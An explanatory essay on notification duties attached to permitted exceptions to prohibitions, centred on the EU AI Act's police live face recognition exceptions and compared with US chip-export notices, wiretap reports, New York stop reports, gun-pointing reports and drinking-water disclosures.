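# Notification duties for permitted exceptions to AI prohibitions

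## Exceptions to prohibitions and the duties attached to them

A notification duty is an obligation to tell a named body about a particular use, before or after it happens. Lawmakers often attach one to a permitted exception, which is a use that would be prohibited if the rule didn't allow it on stated conditions. Police in the European Union who scan faces in a street under an exception to the EU's AI Act must notify two regulators. American companies that ship certain chips to China without an individual licence must first notify the Commerce Department. Judges and prosecutors in the United States report every year on authorised wiretaps, which would otherwise be crimes. Comparable duties apply to intelligence surveillance and to permitted work with banned weapons materials, and AI companies have begun to build something similar for customers who want abilities withheld from everyone else.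 People disagree about whether such duties change what the notifying party does or only record it.

Lawmakers write exceptions because a ban broad enough to stop an abuse usually also stops something they want to allow. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for three purposes. This technology identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Police may use it to look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes from a fixed list. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, give examples of a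 forbidden use and a permitted one. Police may not scan faces to identify a shoplifter. If a kidnapper is about to move a child by car, they may scan for the child, provided that national law allows it and that they limit the search to a set area and duration.

Passers-by undergo the same scan whether the police use is prohibited or permitted. The exceptions are justified by what the police stand to gain. *Recital 33*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, limits them to exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations in which a substantial public interest outweighs the risks.

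Exceptions to a ban make breaches harder to recognise. Under a complete ban, a police van running live face recognition is itself proof of a breach. With an exception, a bystander who sees the van cannot tell whether the officers are looking for a missing child, which is permitted, or a shoplifter, which is not, because the answer is in a police file. A notification duty is one way to give someone outside the police some of that information.

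Not every exception carries a duty to notify. Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not require an employer who relies on that exception to notify anyone. Since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows an exception to this ban where national law recognises a defence, and the clause does not require notification. The law that added this ban did not change the three police exceptions for live face recognition.

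### Four duties that look alike

The most demanding duty attached to exceptions is prior authorisation, which means that a court or other body must approve the use before it begins. The AI Act requires this for each use of live face recognition, and the European Commission takes "each use" literally. Police may install cameras capable of live face recognition in a railway station without asking a judge, but they need an authorisation to use them to look for a terrorist arriving by train. In an emergency, they may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. This is still a request rather than a notification, because under *Recital 35* in the European Commission's edition a refusal obliges the police to stop at once and delete the data.

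A person who has given notice and hears nothing back may as a rule go ahead, usually after a fixed waiting period in which the recipient can object, whereas a person who needs permission must wait until it is granted. In US export law, for example, *License exceptions*, from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that a licence exception lets a company ship, under stated conditions, goods that would otherwise need a licence. One such exception requires 25 days' notice for what Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) calls "gray-zone" chips, which fall just below the limits of the main controls.

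A duty to notify can come close to a duty to seek permission. Under BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in the version of November 2024, the exporter files the notice on the licence application form. On the twenty-fifth day, an online system confirms either that the shipment may go or that the exporter must apply for a licence. An exporter could fairly call this a fast licence. The main difference is that the agency has a fixed deadline, which is paused only for events such as a government shutdown or a prolonged system failure.

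Under Article 5, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) each time they use live face recognition. The article does not specify when, but the Commission's guidelines place the notice after each use. Notice given then cannot stop the use it reports, though it may lead to a penalty for that use or make police more careful next time. The official reasons for the duty also differ somewhat. According to *Recital 36* in the European Commission's edition, the two authorities need the notices to carry out their tasks. This suggests supervision rather than the record-keeping suggested by the guidelines, which mention only the need to report the number of authorisations and their result.

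A periodic report combines many uses into totals, so readers cannot pick out a single use. National authorities send the Commission yearly reports on live face recognition, and the Commission must publish yearly reports based on the combined figures. American wiretap law combines individual notices with totals. Under the federal statute in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, judges and prosecutors file details of each order, and the courts' administrative office compiles them for Congress. Until 2010, a judge had to report within thirty days after an order expired. Congress then moved the deadline to the following January, so judges now report yearly.

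Judging whether notice works requires separating it from the other duties, because laws often impose them together. The AI Act covers permission, notice and yearly totals in a single article. If live face recognition is rare in a country, the reason may be that a judge refuses requests or that writing them is a bother, and the notices may have had no effect. The same article also requires notifications that don't concern a particular use. For example, a government that adopts a national law on live face recognition must send it to the Commission within 30 days.

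### Five features for comparing them

Two duties can both be called notification and have little else in common. They can differ in what triggers the duty, when the notice is due, what it must contain, who receives it, and what the recipient can do.

The event that triggers a notification duty determines what counts as one use. A chip exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to a given buyer. That notice also covers later shipments of the same item, as long as they stay within the quantity and value the exporter stated, which may be estimates of future sales. Whether notice is required can also depend on the destination. In 2024 BIS split the exception in two, so that shipments of the same kinds of chip to certain other destinations need no notice. American judges must report the wiretap applications they refuse as well as those they grant. A duty triggered only by completed uses would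 leave out the refusals, and so any indication of how often the police ask for too much.

The EU notice contains less information than the yearly reports of American prosecutors on wiretaps, even though it covers a single use. It must include at least the information in the Commission's template, and it must leave out sensitive operational data. The Act specifies only two items for the template, the number of decisions on authorisation and their result. The American reports give readers enough to begin judging whether a wiretap was worthwhile. For each wiretap order, they cover roughly how many people the police overheard, how often the conversations were incriminating, what the operation cost, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

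The recipient of a notification may be a regulator, a court, a legislature, a treaty body, the affected person or the public. Its powers and when it is notified matter more than its rank. BIS, a bureau within the US Commerce Department, can halt a shipment by requiring a licence. Congress receives figures on wiretaps months after they end, so it can do little except change the law for future ones.

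| System | Trigger | When due | Contents | Recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU biometric identification | Each police use of live identification in a public place | After each use; prior authorisation is a separate duty | At least the authorisation decisions and their results | Market surveillance authority and data protection authority | Enforce the law; send yearly reports to the Commission |
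| US export notices | First shipment of covered chips to a given buyer | At least 25 days before | The chip's performance figures and how the maker designed and marketed it | Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence, which halts the shipment |
| US wiretap reports | Each order that a judge granted or refused | Yearly, in January (judges) and March (prosecutors) | Offence, duration, people overheard, cost, arrests, convictions | Courts' administrative office, then Congress in June | Set the form of the reports; Congress can change the law |
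| Intelligence reports (US) | Surveillance under foreign-intelligence law, and breaches of its rules | At fixed intervals; breaches sooner | Numbers and breaches, much of it classified | Committees of Congress and a special court | Question officials, refuse renewal of powers, order changes |
| Weapons-treaty declarations | Permitted work with listed chemicals or dangerous organisms | Yearly; for some chemicals also in advance | Sites, substances or programmes, purposes | Treaty body and member states | Inspect, under the chemical treaty; the biological treaty has no inspectors |
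| AI trusted access | A user's application for restricted abilities, then the use itself | Before access, with monitoring afterwards | Identity and intended purpose | Usually the AI company | Refuse, limit or withdraw access |

The last row differs from the others in one respect that matters later. The company that receives the application also sells the service.

### Visible exceptions or respectable ones

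Supporters of notification duties argue that people cannot complain about uses they do not know about. A woman whose face the police compared with a watchlist and discarded a second later will probably never learn of it, so she will not go to court. A regulator notified of each use does not have to wait for a complaint. It can compare the notices with the authorisations and ask about any use that has only one of the two. Yearly totals also let legislators check how an exception is used, provided that the figures separate the purposes. If legislators justified the exception as a way to find abducted children and the figures show mostly drug suspects, they can narrow it, because Article 5 lets member states pass stricter laws. Supporters also argue that police searching for a kidnapped child will be under great pressure to use whatever they have, so a rule that permits and records such uses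 may control them better than a ban they quietly break.

Critics reply that giving a forbidden practice a procedure makes it respectable. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, had warned from the beginning that the AI Act could become a "blueprint" for biometric mass surveillance. According to EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live face recognition in public, and the final Act took a step towards legalising it. Once such a law exists, a police force that wants to scan crowds can point to a completed form instead of defending the practice itself, and the argument shifts to whether the paperwork was in order.

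Some evidence suggests that exceptions spread to other countries. An opinion article, Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), reports that the Serbian government twice tried to legalise thousands of cameras equipped for face recognition, using the supposedly narrow exceptions in the Commission's draft of the Act. If so, writing exceptions into law has a real drawback. This is a weaker objection to notification duties, because the Commission's original 2021 draft required prior authorisation but not notification of each use, which was added during the negotiations.

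Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician and former member of the European Parliament, argues that police could justify permanent scanning of any public space, because European arrest warrants are out for more than 6,000 people over offences on the Act's list. The European Commission rejects this reading in its guidelines. Under them, police may not scan a festival in the hope of catching wanted people, and need reason to believe that a particular suspect will be there. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a series of well-argued requests, each about a different suspect, could still keep the cameras in one station running for much of a year. Notices would reveal such a pattern only if they named the place, which the Act's minimum contents do not guarantee.

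Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the exception with different things. An exception with notice is a defeat compared with the complete ban that EDRi wanted, whatever the notices contain, but it is an improvement, perhaps a large one, over police use that no statute mentions and nobody counts. Both comparisons are legitimate, and which one fits depends on what the police in a given country would have done without the law.

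Another objection is that visitors to a city cannot all be expected to check a website beforehand to find out whether a square is under surveillance. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* attributes this view to Lareo, who spoke in 2021 for the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator of the EU's own institutions. Lareo thought such problems "most likely impossible to solve", and the office wanted a complete ban. The Act sends the notices to regulators instead, so their value depends on the regulators' diligence. Early in 2026, a year after the prohibitions took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under any of them, and found that enforcement powers were divided among many national bodies. Those powers were then only about six months old, so the lack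 of announced action is weak evidence for either side.

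## How a duty to notify could change behaviour

A notification duty needs more than a diligent regulator to restrain anyone. For example, a police officer might be tempted to use live face recognition on a shoplifter and call it a search for a missing child. For the duty to deter this, the officer must first recognise that it covers the search. Someone in the force must then file a notice truthful enough to reveal the misuse. Someone at the regulator must read the notice and see what is wrong, and the regulator must respond in a way that has consequences the officer would want to avoid. Finally, the officer must expect all this beforehand, or learn of it afterwards and be deterred from doing it again.

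Any of these steps can fail while the others work. An officer may honestly believe that trying out a new camera on passers-by does not count as a use. A force may submit its notices on time but give the same stock reason in each one. A regulator with a small staff may file the notices without acting on them. Even if the regulator responds sternly, a fine may not affect the person who ordered the search, because it comes out of the police force's public budget.

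A duty to notify can also restrain someone whose notice nobody reads. An officer who has to write down why this person, in this place, justifies a search may find that a suspicion that felt adequate in the street looks weak in writing. Writing the notice also takes time, which slightly discourages every use, including justified ones, and it leaves a record that a court may demand years later. The duty mainly affects people who mean to comply. It may stop a careless officer, but a dishonest one can invent a reason or file nothing.

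### An illustrative model

Suppose a deliberate misuse is worth B to the person who commits it. If that person gives notice of it, the expected loss is q × L, where L is the loss from punishment and q is the chance that the notice reveals the misuse, the reader sees it and a response follows. If the person hides the misuse, the expected loss is c × (L + P), where c is the chance of discovery by other means and P is the extra penalty for failing to give notice. The person will choose the option with the smaller expected loss, so the duty deters the misuse only if that loss exceeds B.

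Suppose each of the three steps in q works 70% of the time, so q is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If L is 10, the expected loss from notifying is 3.43. If c is 0.1 and P is 5, the expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × (10 + 5), or 1.5. Anyone whose misuse is worth more than 1.5 to them will therefore go ahead without notifying.

| Case | Cost of notifying | Cost of hiding | Cheaper course | Deters misuse worth less than |
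|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 3.43 | 1.5 | Hide | 1.5 |
| Each of the three steps improves to 0.9 | 7.29 | 1.5 | Hide | 1.5 |
| Each of the three steps worsens to 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Notify | 1.25 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.25 | 3.43 | 3.75 | Notify | 3.43 |
| Penalty for silence rises to 25 | 3.43 | 3.5 | Notify | 3.43 |

Under the starting numbers, reading the notices more closely achieves nothing, because the misuser does not send one. For punishment alone to make hiding worse for the misuser than notifying, P would have to exceed 24.3, nearly two and a half times the loss for the misuse itself. Lawmakers may be unwilling to punish a missing form that heavily. Better detection has the same effect once c passes about 0.23. In the third case, the regulator reads notices so poorly that the misuser notifies openly, and the regulator then has the evidence on file.

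When a regulator gets better at reading notices, suspicious ones may become rarer, either because police behave better or because they have stopped sending the incriminating ones. The regulator cannot tell which from the notices alone.

The model assumes that a misuser knows the odds and acts on them. It does not treat false notices separately, although a false notice is less likely to reveal anything and may also avoid the penalty for silence. It also leaves out people who file as a matter of routine and never think of hiding anything, whose honest mistakes can still be corrected if their notices are read more closely. The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of use. A face-recognition operation with a van, several operators and a judge's authorisation has many witnesses, while one employee with a login may have none.

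### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can learn of misconduct by the agencies it supervises, in terms that are now standard in political science. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities, through hearings, documents and inspections, to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, because patrols spend much of their time on conduct that nobody objects to and miss violations outside the sample. Alarms direct attention to conduct that somebody does object to, and the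 complainant does much of the work of finding it.

Notification duties can support either patrols or alarms, depending on who receives the notice. A notice to a regulator makes patrolling easier because it gives the regulator a list of uses to sample. A notice to the affected person lets that person raise an alarm. The EU's notices on live face recognition go only to regulators, so few other people can raise the alarm if the regulators do not patrol.

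Alarms also favour those with the time, money and confidence to complain, such as an industry association. This weakness matters for police powers because a teenager stopped in the street often lacks these resources.

### When New York officers had to hand in their reasons

The closest thing to a clean test comes from street stops in New York. American police normally need probable cause to arrest someone, but a 1968 Supreme Court ruling lets them briefly stop a person on weaker grounds if they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. New York officers recorded each stop on a form of short fields and tick-boxes. They also had to enter details in a notebook, but did not have to hand in those notes. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered them to give a supervisor a photocopy of the entry, with a narrative of their reasons, after every shift. Lawyers suing the city over the stops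 had asked a court for much the same rule only the day before, so officers probably did not expect the order.

Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, used this suddenness to separate the effect of the order from slower changes in crime or staffing. The main analysis covers about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. The share of these stops that turned up a weapon had stayed at about 3.5% for years before the order. Immediately after the order, it rose by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. At the same time, the number of weapon stops fell, by as many as 120 a day in some estimates, while the number that produced a weapon stayed roughly level. Officers had apparently given up the stops least likely to find anything, and homicides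 did not rise sharply.

The main change was that someone would now read the officers' reasons. Officers already had a duty to write them down, though the plaintiffs said they often neglected it, so the result does not prove that writing reasons down restrains the writer. One of the six officers Mummolo interviewed recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors used to look at the notebooks only after an allegation or when a case went to court. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the department had added a patrol to an alarm, or at least its officers believed so. That belief seems to have been enough to reduce the number of stops, which fell before supervisors had had time to punish anyone for a weak reason.

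Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, found that when police made fewer stops during the pandemic and the protests of 2020, for reasons unrelated to paperwork, the share producing contraband generally rose. So although the order changed what New York's officers did, perhaps they simply made fewer stops rather than weighing each one more carefully. Mummolo's partial answer is that weapon stops also fell sharply in 2012, but the share producing a weapon stayed about the same.

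A more serious worry is that officers kept making weak stops but no longer reported them. Mummolo found nearly the same effect among officers in uniform, who run a greater risk in hiding a stop because the person stopped can identify them and complain. The officer is then in trouble if an investigator finds no report. (In the model, such a complaint is an alarm that raises c.) Mummolo thinks large-scale hiding is unlikely but does not rule it out. The study also covers only one city. Only the immediate change can safely be attributed to the order, because the city then lost the lawsuit and changed both its mayor and its police commissioner.

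### The same duty twelve years later

After the city lost, a federal court put the police department under an independent monitor, whose audits measure several steps of the chain separately. Auditors look for stops on body-camera video and check whether a report exists. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) found that officers had properly documented 71% of the stops audited in 2025, up from 61% in 2024. Under-reporting, the share of stops that officers should have reported but did not, was therefore about 29%. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a separate study of camera recordings, found no report for 23% of the people stopped in encounters that officers had labelled as stops.

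These rates are rough estimates. The monitor's auditors took a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, so the raw results describe the sample and not the whole city, as the team explains on its website, NYPD Monitor. The newest figure, from Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, is 18% for the last quarter of 2025, or 7 of only 38 stops. None of these audits can count stops in which officers left their cameras off.

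Reviewing the reports went worse than filing them. In the first half of 2025, supervisors judged 1% of stops unlawful, while the monitor's team put the figure at 11% for the same stops, so supervisors caught at most about one unlawful stop in eleven. The department's own auditors came much closer, at 8%, but their findings led to little action. Local commanders took no action on 97 of 305 stops that the auditors judged unlawful, and rejected the finding in another 29. They gave instructions in 150 cases, made an entry in a feedback system in 21, and imposed formal discipline in 8.

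An officer who knew these figures would have little to fear from reporting an unlawful stop truthfully. Officers may still have left so many stops unreported because they also had little to fear from hiding them. When the consequences of reporting and hiding are both close to zero in the model, the bother of filling in the form is reason enough to skip it, even for a lawful stop. Most reported stops were lawful (91% in late 2025, according to the monitor).

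An episode in southern Brooklyn suggests what it takes to improve filing. Headquarters found unreported stops on video and called senior officers there to account in December 2024 and again in January 2025. They responded mostly with instruction and retraining. By the third meeting, in March, headquarters found only two encounters, or 1%, that lacked a stop report or a form recording consent to a search. Commanders were by then disciplining or reassigning officers with repeated failings, and had disbanded one team. Denerstein credits the improvement to sustained effort by the commanders. In January 2026 headquarters summoned them a fourth time, because commands were again failing to discipline repeat offenders. The evidence covers one district over a few months, with no comparison group, but the pattern is what the model would predict if the chance of discovery and the penalty for silence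 both rose and the penalty then lapsed.

### Reports of pointed guns

Some American police departments require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone without firing. This closely resembles notice of a permitted exception, because pointing a gun at a person is normally a crime, but police are allowed to do it under certain conditions. Researchers can also use police shootings as an outcome measure without relying on these reports, because shootings are hard to hide.

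Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, compared police departments with and without such a rule. They used records of 5,141 police shootings between 2000 and 2015, from a database compiled by volunteers and paid researchers, and a federal survey of more than 1,100 departments' policies in 2013. About 46% of the departments had the rule, and those departments had significantly lower rates of fatal shootings. No other policy they examined was significantly associated with the death rate. In an article for general readers on the site Good Authority, they estimated that the rule would have saved at least 40 lives over the period in the ten departments with the highest rates. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

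They also say that this does not show causation. Their interviews suggested that the departments keenest on good practice may be the ones that choose the rule, and those departments probably differ in training and leadership too. The survey's date is another problem, because a department that adopted the rule in 2012 would count as having it even though most of the deaths came earlier.

Studying one department over time avoids some of these problems. Shjarback and colleagues (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced...?*, studied Dallas, which introduced the rule on 1 January 2013. An article by the researchers, excerpted in Grits for Breakfast's *Why the #txlege should add point-and-report* (2021), gives the main results. Dallas police averaged 15.3 shootings a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 in the six years after it, a fall of 15%. Shootings in which an officer mistook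 a phone or another object for a weapon fell from 18% to 4% of the cases involving a real or perceived gun. Injuries to officers declined slightly.

The timing weakens the case that the rule caused the decline. The decline began in late 2015, nearly three years after the rule took effect, whereas New York's officers changed their conduct at once. A slow change in habits could explain the delay, and so could something else that happened in Dallas around 2015. The numbers are also small. Thirteen shootings a year for six years makes 78, and 4% of that is about three at most. The researchers suggest that officers may draw less often or take longer to look at what is in a person's hand, but they call this speculation.

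Chicago's experience suggests the opposite. Its police have documented gun-pointing since 2020, as a court-supervised reform agreement requires. The mayor at the time had objected that the duty was too onerous. According to WTTW News' *The Number of Times CPD Officers Pointed Their Guns at People Increased* (2025), officers pointed guns at people 4,209 times in 2024, nearly 44% more than in 2022. A deputy chief told the judge that there were no documented cases of unjustified pointing. The unit that reviews the reports had fallen so far behind that, according to the court's monitors, its feedback might concern incidents "of which the officer has little memory".

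These figures do not prove that the duty failed. Reports of every kind of force rose by 47% between 2023 and 2024, and the monitors asked the department whether officers were using more force or reporting more of it. The same question applies to gun-pointing. Some officers also reported incidents that the rule did not cover, which accounted for 777 of the 4,986 reports in one set of figures. The number of people shot by police did not follow the number of reported pointings. It was 17 in both 2022 and 2023, 12 in 2024, and 16 in just over eight months of 2025. Still, whatever the true trend, the duty gives an officer little reason to keep a gun holstered when reviewers almost never object and often read the reports late.

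No stronger body of research backs up the findings from these three cities and one national comparison. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) searched for rigorous American studies of any reform meant to reduce police use of force or complaints against officers. They screened 4,510 records and kept 18 studies, more than half of them on body cameras and none on a reporting rule. Taken together, the reforms were associated with an 11% lower rate of force, but the uncertainty ranged from a 25% fall to a 5% rise.

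### Publishing failures in drinking water

Better evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from outside policing. Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to compile a yearly report that lists any breach of the drinking-water standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide it on request. Those with 501 or more must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 must mail it to their customers, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online. Researchers can therefore compare suppliers above and below each size threshold, before and after 1998.

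In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead did this for 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail the report cut their violations by 30 to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the test to 46,900 suppliers across the country between 1990 and 2001. They matched suppliers on location, ownership, water source and past record. Violations of health standards fell by about a third, and the effect lasted through all four years they could measure. Mailing the report or putting it online had little additional effect that was consistent across their methods. Suppliers also did not appear to trade one danger for another by disinfecting more heavily, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer.

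Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely improved because measuring and reporting taught them to run their plants better, though they had no data to test this. Customers could hardly have switched, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. They could have complained to politicians, but then one might expect larger effects in places with richer, better-educated or more politically sympathetic residents, and the researchers found no such differences. If learning is the explanation, the restraint does not depend on anyone outside reading the reports.

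That explanation is less convincing because the smallest suppliers also had to compile the report and were excused only from publishing it. If compiling it were enough, they should have improved about as much as the others. Perhaps suppliers who expected no requests for the report compiled it less carefully, or perhaps managers dislike seeing their failures in the local paper even if no customer calls. Suppliers had also been reporting violations to regulators for many years before 1998, so as in New York, the reports mostly gave old information to a new audience.

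The comparison with permitted exceptions is imperfect because a contaminated sample is usually an accident, while misuse of face recognition is a choice. The measurements are also limited by what suppliers detect and what states pass on. A 2011 federal audit estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the national regulator, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers sampling in ways that avoided detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not rule out that some suppliers responded to publication by looking less hard for violations, because checking this nationally would have required every supplier's paper records.

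## Notice of every use: the EU rules on live face recognition

New York's officers made fewer weak stops once they had to hand in their reasons. In the European Union, police must notify two regulators each time they use live face recognition, but the AI Act does not require them to tell those regulators why. They give their reasons to a judge, normally before the search. Suppose a seven-year-old girl disappears on her way home from school in a large city, and an hour later a witness sees her with a man outside the main railway station. The police want to use live face recognition on the station's cameras to look for them both.

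### What must be in place before the police can ask

Article 5 allows live face recognition only where it is strictly necessary for one of the three permitted purposes (*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition). The search for the girl counts as a search for an abduction victim. The search for the man comes under the separate purpose of finding suspects, which requires an offence that is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Kidnapping is on the list. In both cases the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they have specifically targeted.

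Under Article 5, each country decides whether to pass a law that allows live face recognition, for all three purposes or only some. Without such a law, the search is illegal even if police are looking for a kidnapped child. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Commission will publish these laws on a public website, and courts may be unable to enforce a law if the government failed to send it to the Commission within the 30-day limit. Article 5 sets no such consequence when police fail to give notice of a search.

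The police force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of how the system could affect people's rights. It covers the system's accuracy, where the faces on the watchlist come from, how often the police expect to use the system, whom it will affect, and how people can complain after a misidentification. The force writes the assessment in general terms before it first puts the system into service, so it contains nothing about the girl. The judge who rules on a particular search should build on it. Article 27 sets out the assessment's contents and also requires the force to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

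The force then registers the system in an EU database. Police systems go into a secure section that holds limited information and is closed to the public. The entry covers only the system and does not record individual searches. In an emergency the police may register afterwards, and the Commission suggests that 24 hours might be a reasonable delay when, for example, a gunman is at large.

### Six hours at the station

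The police ask to use the cameras at three entrances from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., with two faces on the watchlist. They must send the request to a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an earlier case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a public prosecutor who had taken part in an investigation was not independent enough for such a role. The European Commission thinks similar reasoning may apply here.

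The judge must find, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have limited it strictly in time, place and people. In this case the judge reads the witness's statement, sees the photographs and the list of entrances, and grants the request. The judge is the only person outside the police who is certain to learn this much about the search, but knows only what the police plan to do.

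If a train were about to leave, the police could switch the system on before getting an authorisation, provided it was "effectively and objectively impossible" to get one in time. They would have to request one within 24 hours, which the Commission counts from the first comparison of faces, and explain why they had not asked earlier. If the request were refused, they would have to delete the data, including any watchlist they had built for the search. The Commission sees no exceptions, so they would have to delete even a match that had shown where the girl was. If the police challenged the refusal, a trustee could keep the data until a final decision, normally without giving the police access.

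Suppose that by ten o'clock the cameras have compared 40,000 faces and flagged three people. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems normally require two competent people to confirm the match first. Officers dismiss one match on the screen. They hold a father and daughter for ten minutes over another before realising their mistake. The third match is the missing girl, and they find her on a platform.

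### What is left by the end of the year

The force now notifies the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. The notice must leave out sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. In its guidelines the Commission writes only that the notice "does not need to" include such data, which would leave the police free to include it. How much the notice leaves out also depends on how broadly people read the Act's definition. When it discusses the published reports, the Commission suggests that locations and cameras could count as sensitive, even for past investigations. The same term applies to the notices, so a force could argue that even the two regulators should not learn which station it was.

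The two authorities then send the Commission yearly reports, either separately or together, and the Commission uses them to compile the totals it publishes. The table shows who is certain to learn each fact about the search if everyone supplies only what the Act requires.

| Fact about the search | Judge, beforehand | The two regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge authorised it | Yes | Yes | As part of a yearly total |
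| The police were looking for an abducted child | Yes | No | No |
| It covered three entrances of one station for six hours | Yes, as a plan | No | No |
| The cameras compared 40,000 faces | No | No | No |
| Officers held an innocent father and daughter | No | No | No |
| The police found the girl | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because "result" can be read in two ways. The Commission's template must cover the number of decisions on requests for authorisation "and their result". In the Act, this most naturally means whether the judge approved the request. The guidelines, however, mention the number of authorisations and their result, which could mean what the searches achieved. If "result" means only the judge's decision, the figures need not show how many searches found a child.

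Notices are also a poor source for the number of refusals. Police notify only uses, so notices would reveal a refusal only where police had already started in an emergency. To complete the template, the authorities will have to obtain figures for the other refusals from the courts or the police under national rules. The number of authorisations also does not indicate the scale of the searches, since one authorisation might cover an hour at a single door and another several stations for much longer.

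National law can fill most of these gaps. The European Commission lists measures that national law might include, such as a central register with a summary of each use, further reports, and penalties for breaking the rules. The Commission's template could also require more than the minimum. A regulator, and perhaps the public, could then learn about both the outcome for the girl and the mistake about the father.

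### What the notice adds to a judge's approval

A police chief could reasonably argue that notifying the regulators is redundant. The judge has seen the evidence and usually decides before the cameras scan anyone, while the regulators receive a less detailed account after the search is over. If the judge is careful, the regulators may find few problems that the judge missed.

But Article 5 does not require the judge to find out whether the police switched the system off at ten o'clock, or whether someone added faces to the watchlist. A regulator can look into what happened after the approval. It also receives notices about searches that different judges approved, so it may see that one force uses the system far more than others of its size. The notice is probably most useful when the police started without an authorisation and the judge then refused to grant one. The police must then delete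 everything, and a regulator that knows of the case can check that they did.

The minimum notice would not itself reveal any of these breaches. It would be the same even if the police had kept scanning until midnight. In the previous section's model, q (the chance that a notice leads to punishment) would be close to zero for such a breach unless the regulator asked for the police file. The notice is therefore valuable mainly because the regulator learns from it that there is a file to request.

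A regulator that does ask has considerable powers. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, a data protection authority must be able to obtain the information it needs from a police force, and countries can let it order the force to erase data or stop processing it. According to the Commission's guidelines, supervisors can also check later whether data was deleted. A market surveillance authority can investigate breaches of the AI Act but may not interfere with a judge's decisions. Fines are less certain, because the Act lets each country decide how far they apply to its public bodies.

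Both notices may also go to the same office, because a country may choose its data protection authority as the market surveillance authority for police systems. This avoids duplicated work, but it also means that no second office can catch a problem the first one missed. Some of these authorities may struggle to read the notices. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how countries apply data protection rules to police in general. It reports in *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026) that data protection authorities need clearer guidance, training and more resources.

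### Passengers and protesters

None of these notices goes to the passengers whose faces the cameras compared. According to Recital 32 of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, live face recognition can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration has to guess what the cameras there might be doing, and a confidential notice sent to a regulator afterwards does not reassure them, even if the police follow every rule.

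Before the EU settled the final text, civil-liberties groups doubted that use under the exceptions would remain rare. CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, warned in 2023 that without resistance from the European Parliament, police use would become "the rule and not the exception", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. EDRi argued in *Remote biometric identification* that such practices already conflicted with data protection and human rights law.

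The European Commission answers that the EU's legislature has already balanced society's need for security against the risks to the people scanned. Some of the Commission's examples are strict. They rule out untargeted scans of a crowd, and also scanning a neighbourhood for a particular burglar, because burglary is not on the Act's list. A defender of the rules could add that announcing an ongoing search would help a kidnapper.

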